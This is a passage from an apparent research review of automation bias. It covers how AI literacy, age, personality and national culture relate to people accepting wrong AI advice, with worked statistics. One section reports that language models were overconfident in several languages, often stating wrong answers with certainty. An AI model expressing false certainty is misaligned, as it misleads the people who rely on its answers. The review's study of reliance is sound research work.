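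Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI wanted to use it more, even though, on average, they feared it more and thought it less capable. They attribute this to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a program can write a love poem are more likely to feel awe when it does. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it.

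None of these studies gave people wrong advice to reject, so they don't show whether people who are more willing to use AI are also more likely to accept its errors. On the students' scale, a score of 4 meant letting the chatbot write the assignment and then checking its facts, while a score of 2 meant using it only for ideas. A student who scored 4 was more willing to use AI, but might well catch more of its mistakes than a student who scored 2 and built an essay on a false idea from the chatbot. People with low AI literacy could encounter more AI errors because they consult AI more, but this doesn't apply to reviewers, who see the AI's output in every case.

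In another study, of 401 online workers, those who scored lower on a knowledge test reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. This is a problem for measures that add knowledge and use together, such as the index in the aircraft experiments, because they can give the same score to an informed person who rarely uses AI and an uninformed person who uses it all the time.

### Feeling knowledgeable

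People who rate their own AI knowledge highly may be too sure of the work they do with AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT to work on 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. On average, they solved 13 correctly but thought they had solved 16.5. Someone who overestimates their score has little reason to check their answers. (The blog post *The ChatGPT confidence gap*, mentioned earlier, summarises this research.)

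Participants also filled in a 31-item questionnaire on their AI literacy. Those who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores by more (*r* = .21). The correlations for critical appraisal of AI (.10) and practical use of it (.05) were not statistically significant. Technical understanding was not significantly related to how many problems people actually solved or to how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

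The correlation of .21 explains about 4% of the variance, and Fernandes and colleagues advise caution about such small figures. Both measures are also self-ratings, so people who think well of themselves will tend to rate themselves highly on AI knowledge and logic, even if the first has no influence on the second. A quiz on AI would have distinguished participants' actual knowledge from their own estimates of it.

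Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, went further in *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a statement from the Finnish research institute HIIT. Welsch said that AI literacy "might be very technical" and wasn't really helping people work with AI. That may be true, but a questionnaire in which people rate their own knowledge is weak evidence for it.

### Whether lessons help

A lesson on AI could help people recognise wrong advice, or it could just make them accept less advice overall. Suppose an AI is correct on 950 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers accept 95% of its correct outputs and 60% of its wrong ones. One lesson lowers the acceptance of wrong outputs to 40% and doesn't change the acceptance of correct ones. Another also lowers the acceptance of wrong outputs to 40%, but it lowers the acceptance of correct ones to 75%. Reviewers accept ten fewer wrong outputs after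 either lesson, but after the second they also reject 190 more correct ones.

A fall in reliance on AI may not be an improvement if people also ignore more correct advice. Research on short lessons for lay people, such as Chiang and Yin's (2022) *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, therefore needs to be judged by both how often people follow wrong advice and how often they ignore correct advice. In one of the oldest results in the field, Skitka's students obeyed fewer wrong instructions after an explanation of automation errors, but that count doesn't show whether they also ignored more of the correct ones.

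In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a more recent study of students using a chatbot, an AI literacy workshop had clearer effects on behaviour during a science task than on questionnaire answers. Those answers shifted slightly overall, but no single dimension changed significantly after correction for the number of tests. Students' self-ratings predicted neither how they managed their use of the chatbot nor how well they performed. An organisation that judges its AI course by asking staff how much they learned could therefore miss a real benefit, or see one that isn't there. Students who manage a chatbot well may still not catch its errors, since they can ask sensible follow-up questions and believe a wrong reply.

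AI-trained physicians provide a stricter test because they also have medical expertise. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a trial designed to compare the diagnoses of physicians who receive erroneous chatbot recommendations with those of physicians who receive error-free ones. The physicians can choose whether to use the chatbot, as they could at work. According to the trial's registry entry, *Trust or Verify?*, the chatbot is ChatGPT-4o.

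This design can establish whether trained physicians remain vulnerable, but not how much their training helped, because it includes no untrained physicians. If wrong advice lowered trained physicians' accuracy by 10 percentage points and would have lowered untrained physicians' accuracy by 25, the training would have prevented more than half of the harm, but the trial would show only the 10-point drop. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial with 60 physicians, also recruited only physicians with AI training. It tests whether they reason better with access to a chatbot, a question mostly about the benefits of good advice.

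Employers and manufacturers often provide much less than a course. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how, in 2023, Tesla responded to an investigation into Autopilot crashes by recalling two million cars for a software update. The update added alerts and checks but no training, and drivers could skip the written summary they were given. The researchers recommend qualification standards for users' understanding, which makes sense for a system that can kill people, but the value of these standards depends on what knowledge they test.

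### General facts or this system's errors

A general fact such as "chatbots sometimes invent things" applies equally to every output, so a reviewer can't use it to decide which ones to reject. Reviewers who take it seriously have to check everything, and those who don't have time may go back to checking very little. Knowing that a particular system tends to confuse daily and weekly doses is more useful, because the reviewer then knows to check the dosing schedule.

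Some evidence also suggests that experiencing a system's errors reduces automation bias, provided that people find out about the errors. In the chatbot persuasion experiments and in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who got feedback were better at resisting wrong answers, and in the puzzles they also accepted slightly more of the right ones. Good training should have both effects, but Shaw and Nave also paid these participants for right answers, so feedback may not explain the whole difference in the puzzles.

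Feedback did not significantly reduce people's acceptance of bad advice in the income-prediction experiment by Ma, Shi and colleagues, perhaps because the feedback was about their own mistakes and not the AI's. In the experiments where feedback did help, researchers measured its effect within the same session, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

There is less evidence that general knowledge of AI protects against automation bias. The aircraft survey suggests that people who know a lot about AI may use advice somewhat better, but few participants knew that much, and the cadets' advantage didn't correspond to their AI background. It would be hard to justify claiming that passing a course or using AI every day protects someone.

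Ordinary use doesn't reliably provide this feedback, because reviewers may never learn about the errors they accept. Knowledge of a system's errors can also go out of date, because a new version of the model may stop confusing daily and weekly doses and start making a mistake the reviewer has never seen.

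## Age and reliance on automated aids

Age is a poor guide to who will catch an AI's mistakes, because experiments on age and automation bias have had mixed results. Some support the prediction that older people distrust new technology, and so ignore an aid's good advice but also avoid being misled by its bad advice. Others support the opposite prediction, that older people rely on aids too much because they have less attention to spare and less confidence in their own abilities. Several experiments support neither prediction.

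*Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) describes the same conflict in driving research. In experiments, older adults tended to trust and depend on automation too much, but in opinion surveys they were more negative than younger adults about self-driving cars. Both findings could be true, since someone may refuse to buy a self-driving car but still believe whatever its display shows when riding in one.

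### Evidence for each prediction

McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, had 45 young and 45 elderly adults screen X-ray images of luggage, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid flagged 90% of the bags it should have flagged and 25% of those it shouldn't have. It made younger participants better at telling the two kinds of bag apart but didn't help the older ones. Both groups thought it equally accurate, and the researchers took this as a sign that older people under-used its advice.

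By the formula given earlier, the aid's sensitivity (*d′*) was about 1.96. Any participant with a lower *d′* could have improved by copying all of the aid's answers. People who ignore an aid gain nothing from it, and neither do those who follow it often but mostly on the wrong cases.

Geoffrey Ho's medication study supports the opposite prediction. Ho published it in 2005 as a thesis, *Age differences in trust and reliance of a medication management system*, and as an article with Wheatley and Scialfa. Older and younger people followed a simulated medication schedule while a computer reminded them what to take, when and how much. The computer sometimes missed a dose or gave the wrong amount. Ho, Kiff and colleagues report in *A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users* that older people trusted the system more and were more likely to miss a dose when no reminder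 came (an omission error) and to take a wrong dose on the computer's advice (a commission error).

Older participants over-relied more often when the system was highly accurate, but they still did so frequently when it was right only 67.5% of the time. They monitored it no less than younger people did, so a lack of checking doesn't explain their errors. Ho and colleagues suspect that older participants found it harder to remember the right dose, and so had nothing to compare the advice with. If so, some of them might have made the same errors without the aid, but the account includes no figures on unaided performance to check this.

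Ho and colleagues suggest that a nearly perfect aid may do older users less harm than a less accurate one, even if they stop watching it, as is often feared. Arithmetic supports this suggestion. In 100 reminders, an aid with 67.5% accuracy makes about 32 errors, and a user who accepts half of those makes 16 mistakes. An aid with 95% accuracy makes five errors, so a user who accepts all of them makes only five mistakes.

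Honeywell, where Ho and colleagues worked, had also tested a monitoring and reminder system in the homes of eleven older people in 2003. After several months, most were still checking its reports every day. One user complained that the system had reminded her to take a medicine she had taken half an hour earlier. The reminder was working as designed, because she had taken the medicine one minute outside the allowed window. These users don't seem to accept whatever a machine tells them, though eleven homes are too few to generalise from.

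### Trusting more but checking more

Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, separated what people said about an aid from what they did with it. Sixty students aged 18 to 24 and 60 adults aged 65 to 75 drove a simulated farm vehicle for an hour. They steered by using the arrow keys to keep a square in the middle of a box, while a collision warning system monitored for deer. To check for deer themselves, they had to hold down the space bar, which stopped them from steering.

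The warning system was right in 95.4% of the 240 fifteen-second periods. For half of the participants, ten of its eleven errors were false alarms, and for the other half, ten were missed deer. Participants had a collision if they obeyed a false alarm or failed to react to a deer.

Older participants rated their trust in the system higher than younger ones did, except when all the errors came in the second half of the hour. They also checked its alarms more often, though the two groups checked about equally often when there was no alarm. If the numbers of checks are normally distributed, the published statistics imply that a randomly chosen older participant would check more alarms than a randomly chosen younger one about two times in three. The questionnaire alone would therefore have suggested that older participants were more at risk of automation bias, but their checking suggested the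 opposite.

The older participants' extra checking did not make them better at the task. Younger participants lost less land to collisions and steered more accurately. In both this experiment and the medication study, older people checked at least as much as younger people but still made more errors. They may have trouble taking in what they see when they check, or acting on it quickly enough.

### Adjusting to an aid's accuracy

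Older participants also took longer to adapt to the kind of error the warning system made. When it mostly missed deer, its alarms were nearly always right, so checking them wasted time. With errors spread over the whole hour, many of the younger participants worked this out after about 30 minutes and began to rely on the alarms. Most of the older participants were still checking alarms at the end. They were slow to learn, but this isn't automation bias, since checking a true alarm only takes extra time.

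Ho and colleagues describe a similar result from experiments by Sanford and Maule. Three machines produced 60%, 30% and 10% of the faults. A meter showed when there was a fault, and participants had to find out which machine had caused it. Younger adults learned to check the worst machine first, but older adults did not.

In an earlier experiment by Sanchez, Fisk and Rogers, however, older adults seemed more sensitive to an aid's accuracy. Participants counted objects in a driving video while an aid helped them monitor gauges, and the aid was right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. Older adults trusted the 60% aid less than the 80% aid, while younger adults trusted the two about equally. Older adults also did worse at counting when the aid was less accurate. Sanchez suggests that an aid's errors make it harder to do two tasks at once, and that older people feel this more. So they may notice that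 an aid is causing them trouble without finding a better way to check it.

### A diabetes app with a face

Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, found no such disadvantage for older people. They asked 45 students aged 18 to 26 and 45 adults aged 64 to 83, none of them diabetic, to answer 30 questions about managing diabetes. A third of each group worked alone. The others had a simulated smartphone app that suggested an answer and showed either a picture of gears or a photograph of a smiling doctor. The app was wrong on ten questions. Participants could agree with it, disagree, or take a 30-second penalty to look at the other options first.

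| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the app | 49% | 54% |
| Right answers with the app (gears) | 62% | 63% |
| Right answers with the app (doctor) | 65% | 66% |
| Trust in the app, out of 7 (gears) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Trust in the app, out of 7 (doctor) | 5.40 | 5.12 |

The app helped both age groups, and the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in reliance on it. Someone who copied every answer from the app would have scored 67%, and on average neither group did better than that.

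The photograph of the doctor raised younger people's trust but not older people's. Average trust was higher in the older group with the gears and in the younger group with the doctor. If a picture can reverse which group is more trusting, one experiment can't establish that older people trust automation more. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, similarly found that trust among young adults, military personnel and older adults depended on the combination of the group, the technology's type and accuracy, and how much of the task it did.

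Pak and colleagues' results don't rule out a substantial age difference in reliance. They scored each response from 1 (disagreeing at once) to 4 (agreeing at once), combining responses to right and wrong advice. Older people averaged 3.22 and younger people 3.14. But only 30 people in each age group had the app, so the true average for older people could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.10 lower than for younger people to 0.26 higher. The top of that range is 0.7 standard deviations.

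### When people are busy

Ho and colleagues think that age matters only under a high workload. In a flight simulation by Vincenzi and Mouloua, people had to steer, manage fuel and supervise an automated monitoring system at once. Older adults missed more of the automation's failures than younger adults did. Earlier studies with only one or two tasks found no difference between age groups.

The idea that being busy exposes an age difference is plausible, because most people's working memory declines with age. But it rests largely on comparisons between experiments, and Vincenzi and Mouloua's older participants did not rate their workload any higher than the younger ones did. Textor (2020), in *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults’ Performance*, varied the workload within one experiment. Wrong automation harmed both age groups' performance equally, and only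 when the workload was low, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

### Comparing people of equal skill

Like reviewer A in the earlier example, older people might accept more wrong advice only because they do worse at the task unaided. Suppose a study sorts everyone by an unaided test and then counts how much of an AI's wrong advice they accept:

| | Younger | Older | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
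| Share who do well on the unaided test | 70% | 30% | |
| Wrong advice accepted by people who do well | 30% | 33% | 3 points |
| Wrong advice accepted by people who do badly | 60% | 63% | 3 points |
| Wrong advice accepted by everyone | 39% | 54% | 15 points |

The overall figures are weighted averages: 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 60% = 39% for younger people, and 0.3 × 33% + 0.7 × 63% = 54% for older people. Of the 15-point gap, 3 points are the difference between younger and older people of equal skill, and the other 12 arise because fewer older people do well on the task unaided.

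The 15-point gap is the relevant one for a company that sells a medication app to the public, because its older customers would accept more errors, whatever the reason. An employer who has already tested applicants' skill should expect only the 3-point gap, and would learn very little more from their age.

Time limits also complicate the comparison. Pak and colleagues gave older participants four minutes per question and younger ones two, to allow for slower reading and mouse use. Without the app, older participants took 89 seconds on average and younger ones 40. If everyone had been limited to one minute, many older participants would probably have run out of time, and accepting the app's suggestion would have been an easy way to finish. Such a limit could make older people appear much more prone to automation bias when they were only slower.

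### Age or generation

Older and younger people also belong to different generations. Sanchez's older participants were born around the 1930s, and those still alive would now be roughly 85 to 95. When Pak and colleagues ran their experiment, 52% of Americans aged 18 to 29 owned a smartphone, compared with 11% of those over 65, so the app may have seemed ordinary to the students but strange to many of the older group. People who are 70 today were 55 then, and many have used smartphones for years.

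A study done in a single year can't separate age from generation, because everyone aged 70 that year was born at about the same time. Sanchez's experiment could be repeated now with 70-year-olds born in the 1950s. Age would be the more likely explanation if they behaved like the 70-year-olds of 2006, and generation would be if they behaved more like the students of 2006. Even then, 20 more years of living with automation could have changed how people of any age behave.

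Experience can affect reliance in the same way as age. Sanchez also tested 20 young adults who had driven tractors and harvesters. Like the older participants, they relied less on the alarms than the students did, although they were similar in age to the students. If many of the older participants had been retired farmers, an effect of farming experience would have looked like an effect of age.

The volunteers were not typical of their age groups either. The younger ones were university students earning course credit. Sanchez chose older people in good health, and all of Pak's participants had used computers for more than five years. Older people who are ill or new to computers might have done worse. Sanchez's older participants did worse than the students on tests of mental speed and short-term memory but better on vocabulary. Checking a chatbot's prose may depend more on vocabulary than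 steering a tractor does, so the age gap could be smaller or even reversed there. These experiments all predate ChatGPT, so they can't show whether it is.

For an employer, the biggest gap in this evidence is that neither Sanchez nor Pak and colleagues tested anyone between 30 and 63, the ages of most people who might review AI output at work. Older reviewers also tend to have more years in the job, which may matter more than their age. In the experiment by Rosbach's group, the pathologists with the longest careers, who were presumably also among the oldest, relied on the AI least.

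## Personality and national culture

Personality only weakly predicts who will accept an AI's mistakes. Some traits correlate with how much people say they trust AI, but the same traits often fail to predict how people use its advice, or predict the opposite of what their stated trust would suggest. Research on national culture mostly compares average attitudes, which are a poor basis for judging an individual reviewer.

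### The traits and what they might do

Most personality researchers use the Big Five, five broad traits on which everyone falls somewhere between low and high:

- extraversion, meaning how sociable, energetic and assertive someone is;
- agreeableness, meaning how kind, cooperative and trusting they are;
- conscientiousness, meaning how organised they are and how far they think before acting;
- neuroticism, meaning how easily they become anxious, tense or sad;
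- openness, meaning how curious and imaginative they are.

People with an internal locus of control believe that what happens to them depends mostly on their own actions, while people with an external locus of control attribute it to luck or to powerful people.

These traits could plausibly affect automation bias. An agreeable reviewer may be reluctant to contradict the system. A conscientious reviewer should open more of the letters, but one who likes following rules may also follow a system the employer has approved. A reviewer with an internal locus of control should prefer their own judgement.

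Many of these arguments can also support the opposite prediction. Hass (2019), in *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, predicted that people high in neuroticism would use automation less, while Asbach, Graf-Vlachy and Fügener (2025), in *The Type to Listen to the Machine?*, predicted that they would use AI advice more. Both predictions are plausible, because an anxious person may worry about the machine's mistakes or about their own.

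### What people say about trust

At least 58 empirical papers on personality and trust in AI systems, including robots and self-driving cars, appeared between 2008 and 2021. This table shows roughly how many tested each of the Big Five, and how many highlighted a link with trust:

| | Papers testing the trait | More trust | Less trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Openness | 19 | 8 | 0 |
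| Extraversion | 23 | 5 | 1 |
| Conscientiousness | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| Neuroticism | 21 | 0 | 3 |

If agreeableness were unrelated to trust, 20 tests should produce about one significant result by chance, in either direction. Nine in the same direction is far more than that, so the link is probably real. It is probably also small, since over half of the papers that looked for a link did not highlight one. The counts may overstate the evidence for all five traits, because researchers who measure trust in several ways tend to write about whichever result was significant.

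The link can also change once people have used the system. Merritt and Ilgen (2008) had participants search X-ray images of luggage with an automated aid. They distinguished dispositional trust, which people bring with them, from history-based trust, which people form by using the aid, and found that the two related differently to other characteristics. Liang, Gao and colleagues (2023) draw the same distinction for automated driving in *Personality Affects Dispositional Trust and History-Based Trust in Different Ways*.

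In an experiment by Elson and colleagues (2018), extraverts initially trusted an automated agent more than introverts did. When the agent then confidently recommended something unexpected, extraverts' trust fell and introverts' trust rose. A questionnaire that ranks two reviewers by trust could therefore give the opposite order after such a recommendation.

### What people do with the aid

Hass's dissertation compares stated trust with behaviour in the same people. In the first study, 349 students filled in questionnaires on personality and trust. In the second, another 244 students did the same and then looked at 100 photographs of skin, about half of which showed cancer. For each photograph, they could either judge whether it showed cancer or leave the decision to an automated aid. The aid was right 60% of the time, about as often as untrained students had been on the same photographs,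 so neither choice was obviously better. Participants learned the right answer after every photograph.

These are the correlations with trust, measured by three statements from the 1993 complacency scale, and with how often participants used the aid:

| | Trust, first study | Trust, second study | Use of the aid, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .01 | .12 | .06 |
| Agreeableness | .13 | .00 | −.04 |
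| Conscientiousness | .18 | .02 | .08 |
| Neuroticism | −.02 | −.08 | −.09 |
| Openness | .07 | .12 | .02 |
| Internal locus of control | .20 | .25 | .06 |

Agreeableness and conscientiousness were significantly related to trust in the first study but not in the second, although both samples were students at the same kind of university. Only internal locus of control was related to trust in both studies, and the relationship was positive. Hass had expected people who feel in control of their lives to trust automation less, as at least two later papers found. The positive relationship may arise because people who feel in control of events also feel in control of their machines.

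None of the traits significantly predicted use of the aid. With 244 people, the study could have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one. The strongest correlation was −.09, for neuroticism, and its true value could plausibly be between about −.22 and +.03.

Handing over a decision is different from accepting wrong advice, though. Hass's participants had to choose whether to hand over the decision before they saw the aid's answer, so they never had a chance to reject a wrong one.

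In *Do I want to work with this AI?*, Asbach and colleagues (2024) had 595 participants forecast the demand for ten products. Participants then saw an AI's advice and could revise their forecasts. People high in agreeableness or neuroticism used the advice more, and people high in openness used it less. Extraversion and conscientiousness made no detectable difference.

For two of the traits, this is the opposite of the results on stated trust. People high in openness tend to say they trust AI more but used its advice less, and people high in neuroticism showed the reverse. If both sets of results are right, an employer who hired anxious people as reviewers because they say they distrust AI would get reviewers who rely on it.

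The results on stated trust and those of the forecasting study may not both be right. In an experiment with an automated threat detector, the participants who stayed distrustful tended to be high in neuroticism and were the least likely to follow its recommendations blindly. That fits the results on trust and contradicts the forecasting study.

The forecasting result also covers both good and bad advice. Asbach wanted to find out why people neglect helpful advice from AI, so a participant who used more advice was not necessarily making a mistake.

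Stress may account for some of the inconsistency. When 161 students watched two or four displays for threats, with automation that was right 75% or 95% of the time, those high in neuroticism performed worse in some conditions and generally felt more stressed. All five traits were related to some measure of workload or stress, but the pattern depended on the task. For example, extraverts and agreeable people worried more than others in some conditions and less in others. Someone who reviews 20 cases a day well might therefore do poorly with 200.

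### Right and wrong advice counted separately

Studies that relate the Big Five to how people respond to wrong advice alone are hard to find, but two linked experiments do this for some narrower traits. In the first, Küper and Krämer, in *Psychological traits and appropriate reliance*, had 250 members of the public sort artworks by period with an AI's help. People said they trusted the AI more if they had a high propensity to trust technology, liked engaging with it or believed they could control it. That last belief is close to an internal locus of control, but applies only to technology. Trust in turn affected how much people relied on the advice.

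Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, then repeated the test with 223 dermatologists. Each classified 24 images of skin lesions, first alone and then with advice that was wrong on five of them. Of the three traits, only propensity to trust predicted trust or reliance this time. Belief in one's control over technology and need for cognition had no detectable effect on either.

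The dermatologists rarely changed their minds. They switched to the AI's answer in 14% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong (82 of 569), but in only 10% of cases where they were wrong and the AI was right (139 of 1,384). These switches give little support to Küper and colleagues' conclusion that the dermatologists could to some extent tell good advice from bad. Küper and colleagues based that conclusion on the dermatologists giving slightly more weight to good advice overall.

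Among dermatologists, each extra point on the propensity-to-trust questionnaire was associated, through greater trust in the AI they used, with accepting about 2.5 percentage points more of the correct advice that contradicted them. It was also associated with abandoning about 3 percentage points more of their own correct answers. A reviewer with a low score would therefore probably let fewer of the AI's errors through but also reject more of its correct advice.

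These effects are smaller than the paper suggests. It reports that trust in the AI explained 24% of the variance in relative AI reliance and 21% in relative self-reliance, but the test statistics printed beside those figures give about 6% and 4%. The paper seems to give the correlations, .24 and .21, instead of their squares. Some of the unexplained variance is surely noise, since the average dermatologist had only two or three cases in which they were right and the AI was wrong.

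Küper and colleagues think the other traits stopped mattering because dermatologists could rely on their own knowledge, while most people sorting artworks had little to go on. This is reasonable, but the two experiments also had different stakes. Either way, a trait that predicts trust among lay people may not predict it among the professionals an employer would choose from.

### Dimensions of national culture

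Researchers who compare countries usually borrow from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who derived several dimensions of national culture from surveys of IBM employees. Three of them come up most often in work on automation:

- individualism is how far people see themselves as independent individuals, and not mainly as members of a family or group;
- power distance is how far the less powerful accept and expect that power is unequally distributed;
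- uncertainty avoidance is how uncomfortable people are with ambiguity.

The usual argument starts with deference, since people in cultures with high power distance may be used to accepting instructions from above and may treat a computer's recommendation as an instruction. People in less individualistic cultures may be more willing to go along with whatever their organisation has adopted. People in cultures with high uncertainty avoidance may be relieved to get a definite answer from a machine.

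Like neuroticism, each cultural dimension could plausibly either raise or lower susceptibility to automation bias. A manager in a country with high power distance may regard the computer as a subordinate and overrule it freely. People who value their group may distrust advice from outside it, and people who dislike uncertainty may especially dislike unfamiliar technology. Because researchers can use these dimensions to explain almost any result afterwards, a study is convincing only if they stated their predictions in advance.

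### The United States, Taiwan and Turkey

*Relation between trust attitudes towards automation, Hofstede's cultural dimensions and big five personality traits* (Chien et al., 2016) compared attitudes in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. Average trust in automation was highest among American participants and lowest among Turkish participants. Agreeable and conscientious people tended to trust automation more.

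The argument from deference predicts the reverse. On Hofstede's scales, Turkey scores highest of the three on both power distance and uncertainty avoidance, and the United States scores lowest. But three countries are too few to show much, because any two rankings of three countries will be either identical or exactly reversed one time in three by chance. The countries also differ in wealth, in how much automation people use and in many other ways.

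People's attitudes toward automation also differ from their reliance on it. In *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* (2018), Chien's group had people in the same three countries detect targets with an automated aid, and varied the aid's accuracy and the workload. Initial trust differed between countries, but changes in accuracy and workload had broadly similar effects in all three. This similarity is probably more useful than the difference in trust to someone designing a review process, because it suggests that what affects reliance in one country will often affect it in another.

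Large opinion surveys that rank countries by their trust in AI measure automation bias even less directly. They record how favourably people speak about AI, but they don't test whether respondents would reject a wrong answer from it. The nine-country aircraft experiment did test behaviour, but it gives no separate curve for each country.

### The same hedge in another language

People in different countries may also respond differently to AI because they read its answers in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied the phrases that language models use to express certainty or doubt in five languages, and how much people relied on answers containing those phrases.

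The models were overconfident in every language, often expressing certainty about wrong answers. They hedged most in Japanese and expressed certainty most in German and Mandarin. But people reading Japanese were more likely than people reading English to rely on a hedged answer.

Hedging is a normal part of polite Japanese, so a phrase that translates as "I think" may be a weaker warning than it is in English. A reader who ignores it may be reading the language correctly, so this behavior doesn't show that Japanese people are more prone to automation bias. However, a company that tests its chatbot's warnings only in English may find that they are less effective in Japanese.

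### From a country to a person

Even if countries truly differ in average susceptibility to automation bias, a manager can infer very little about an individual applicant from nationality. Suppose that people in one country accept 46% of an AI's wrong advice on average and people in another accept 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in each. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the first country will accept more wrong advice than one from the second about 58 times in 100. The other 42 times, a manager who chose the person from the second country based on nationality would have chosen the worse reviewer. Nationality would explain about 2% of the variance between people in the two countries.

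A relationship found across countries can also reverse among the people within them. If one country averages 3 out of 7 on deference and 5 on trust in AI, and another averages 5 on deference and 4 on trust, the country with higher average deference has lower average trust. Yet within each country, the most deferential people could still trust AI most. Hofstede's dimensions describe countries, so learning how deferential a particular Turkish or American reviewer is requires asking or observing that person.

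### When translated questions mean different things

Before comparing average questionnaire scores across languages, researchers must show that equally trusting people would give the same answers in each language. Otherwise, a difference in scores may come from the translation. Suppose a six-item trust questionnaire includes two statements about "depending on" a machine, and the translated phrase suggests helplessness. If equally trusting people rate those two statements 0.6 points lower in translation, their average score will be 0.2 points lower, and people in their country will look less trusting of AI than they are. People in some countries may also avoid the ends of a scale, whatever the question.

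Researchers test a scale for measurement invariance by checking whether, across languages, its statements group together in the same way, each statement is equally closely tied to the underlying attitude, and people with the same attitude give the same average rating. A scale that passes only the first two tests can show whether trust is related to age or use of AI in each country, but it can't show in which country people trust AI more.

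Good internal consistency in each language does not show that a translated scale measures the same thing as the original, because people can answer mistranslated statements consistently. Two scales with "trust" in their titles may also measure different things. Among the English-speaking university students in Hass's first study, for example, trust in other people correlated at +.11 with one measure of trust in automation and at −.14 with another.

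Counting how often people accept wrong advice avoids some of these problems, but only if the cases are equally hard in each language. For example, the workplace scenarios that Mizrak and colleagues wrote for employees in Türkiye might be easier or harder for employees in Germany, who work under different rules. To tell which group was more easily misled, researchers would first need to measure how well each handles the same scenarios without advice.

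## Why personal traits explain so little

Most proposed traits explain only a few per cent of the differences in how people use automated aids, and several explain no detectable share. Personal traits may hardly matter, or researchers may have measured the traits or the behaviour too poorly to detect a link.

### People, systems and surroundings

In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) pooled correlations from ten papers, which estimates the strength of a link better than a single experiment does. Characteristics of the person had an average correlation with trust of .09, and those of the task and surroundings .11, neither clearly different from zero. The robot's characteristics averaged .24, and its performance alone .34. When the researchers later widened the analysis to all kinds of automation, the averages were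 .16 for people and .41 for the automation.

These averages may understate the effect of a single trait, because traits that raise trust and traits that lower it cancel out when averaged. They also depend on how much the researchers varied the robot's performance. Comparing a robot that always works with one that fails half the time will produce a stronger link between performance and trust than comparing robots that fail 5% and 10% of the time.

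Sitong Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, pooled 592 results from 104 articles on AI, nearly all from before research on ChatGPT took off. These are some of the average correlations with trust in AI, after correction for unreliable questionnaires:

| Characteristic | Correlation with trust in AI |
|---|---|
| Person: attitude to technology | .65 |
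| Person: attitude to AI | .25 |
| Person: propensity to trust | .25 |
| Person: experience with AI | .20 |
| Person: emotional stability | .11 |
| Person: agreeableness | .10 |
| Person: age | −.01 (not significant) |
| Person: conscientiousness | −.05 (not significant) |
| AI: quality of its information | .37 |
| AI: transparency | .26 |
| AI: performance | .24 |
| Context: whether other people favour using AI | .57 |

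By these figures, a person's propensity to trust matters about as much as the AI's performance, so the system doesn't always matter more than the person. The .65 correlation for attitude to technology explains less than its size suggests, because liking technology and trusting AI are nearly the same thing. Age and personality are more clearly separate from trust, and their correlations are close to zero.

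*Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of 2,187 people in China, reports that AI's characteristics, especially its warmth and competence, affected trust more than characteristics of the person or the context did. But the respondents presumably rated warmth and competence themselves. If two people rate the same chatbot differently, the analysis counts a difference between the people as a characteristic of AI.

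### Trust and behaviour

The meta-analyses concern trust much more than behaviour. Hancock and colleagues included only studies that measured trust as an outcome. A later meta-analysis led by Alexandra Kaplan did the same, and found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust in AI. In *Trust in AI*, a talk about that analysis, Hancock (2021) called the rigorous research on the subject "threadbare".

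*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected correlations between how much people said they trusted an aid and how much they used it or followed its advice. The average correlation was .15, which explains about 2% of the variance, though individual results ranged from −.23 to .71. People who trusted automation more tended to look at it less (*r* = −.31), but that average comes from only 41 people. The published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), adds that making automation more accurate raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised use.

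A trait that affects behaviour only through trust will be a very weak predictor of that behaviour. If agreeableness correlates with trust at .10, and trust correlates with use at .15, agreeableness should correlate with use at .015 (.10 × .15). Yu found a stronger link between trust and trusting behaviour, at .26, but using that figure raises the result only to .026.

Traits can also affect behaviour directly, sometimes in the opposite direction from their effect on stated trust. In the same meta-analysis, older people said they trusted AI slightly less (−.06) but behaved as if they trusted it slightly more (.13).

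### How noise hides a link

If researchers measure two things unreliably, the correlation between them looks weaker than it is. Statisticians call this attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose a trait correlates at .40 with people's real tendency to accept wrong advice, and that the questionnaire measuring the trait has a reliability of 0.80 and the behavioural test 0.30. A test with four faulty cases would have about that reliability, on the more cautious of the earlier estimates. The observed correlation will be about .40 × √(0.80 × 0.30), or .20, so the trait will seem to explain 4% of the variance instead of 16%.

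This table shows the same trait and questionnaire with better and worse behavioural tests. The last column gives the number of participants a study would need for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result:

| Reliability of the behavioural test | Observed correlation | Variance explained | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | .11 | 1% | about 610 |
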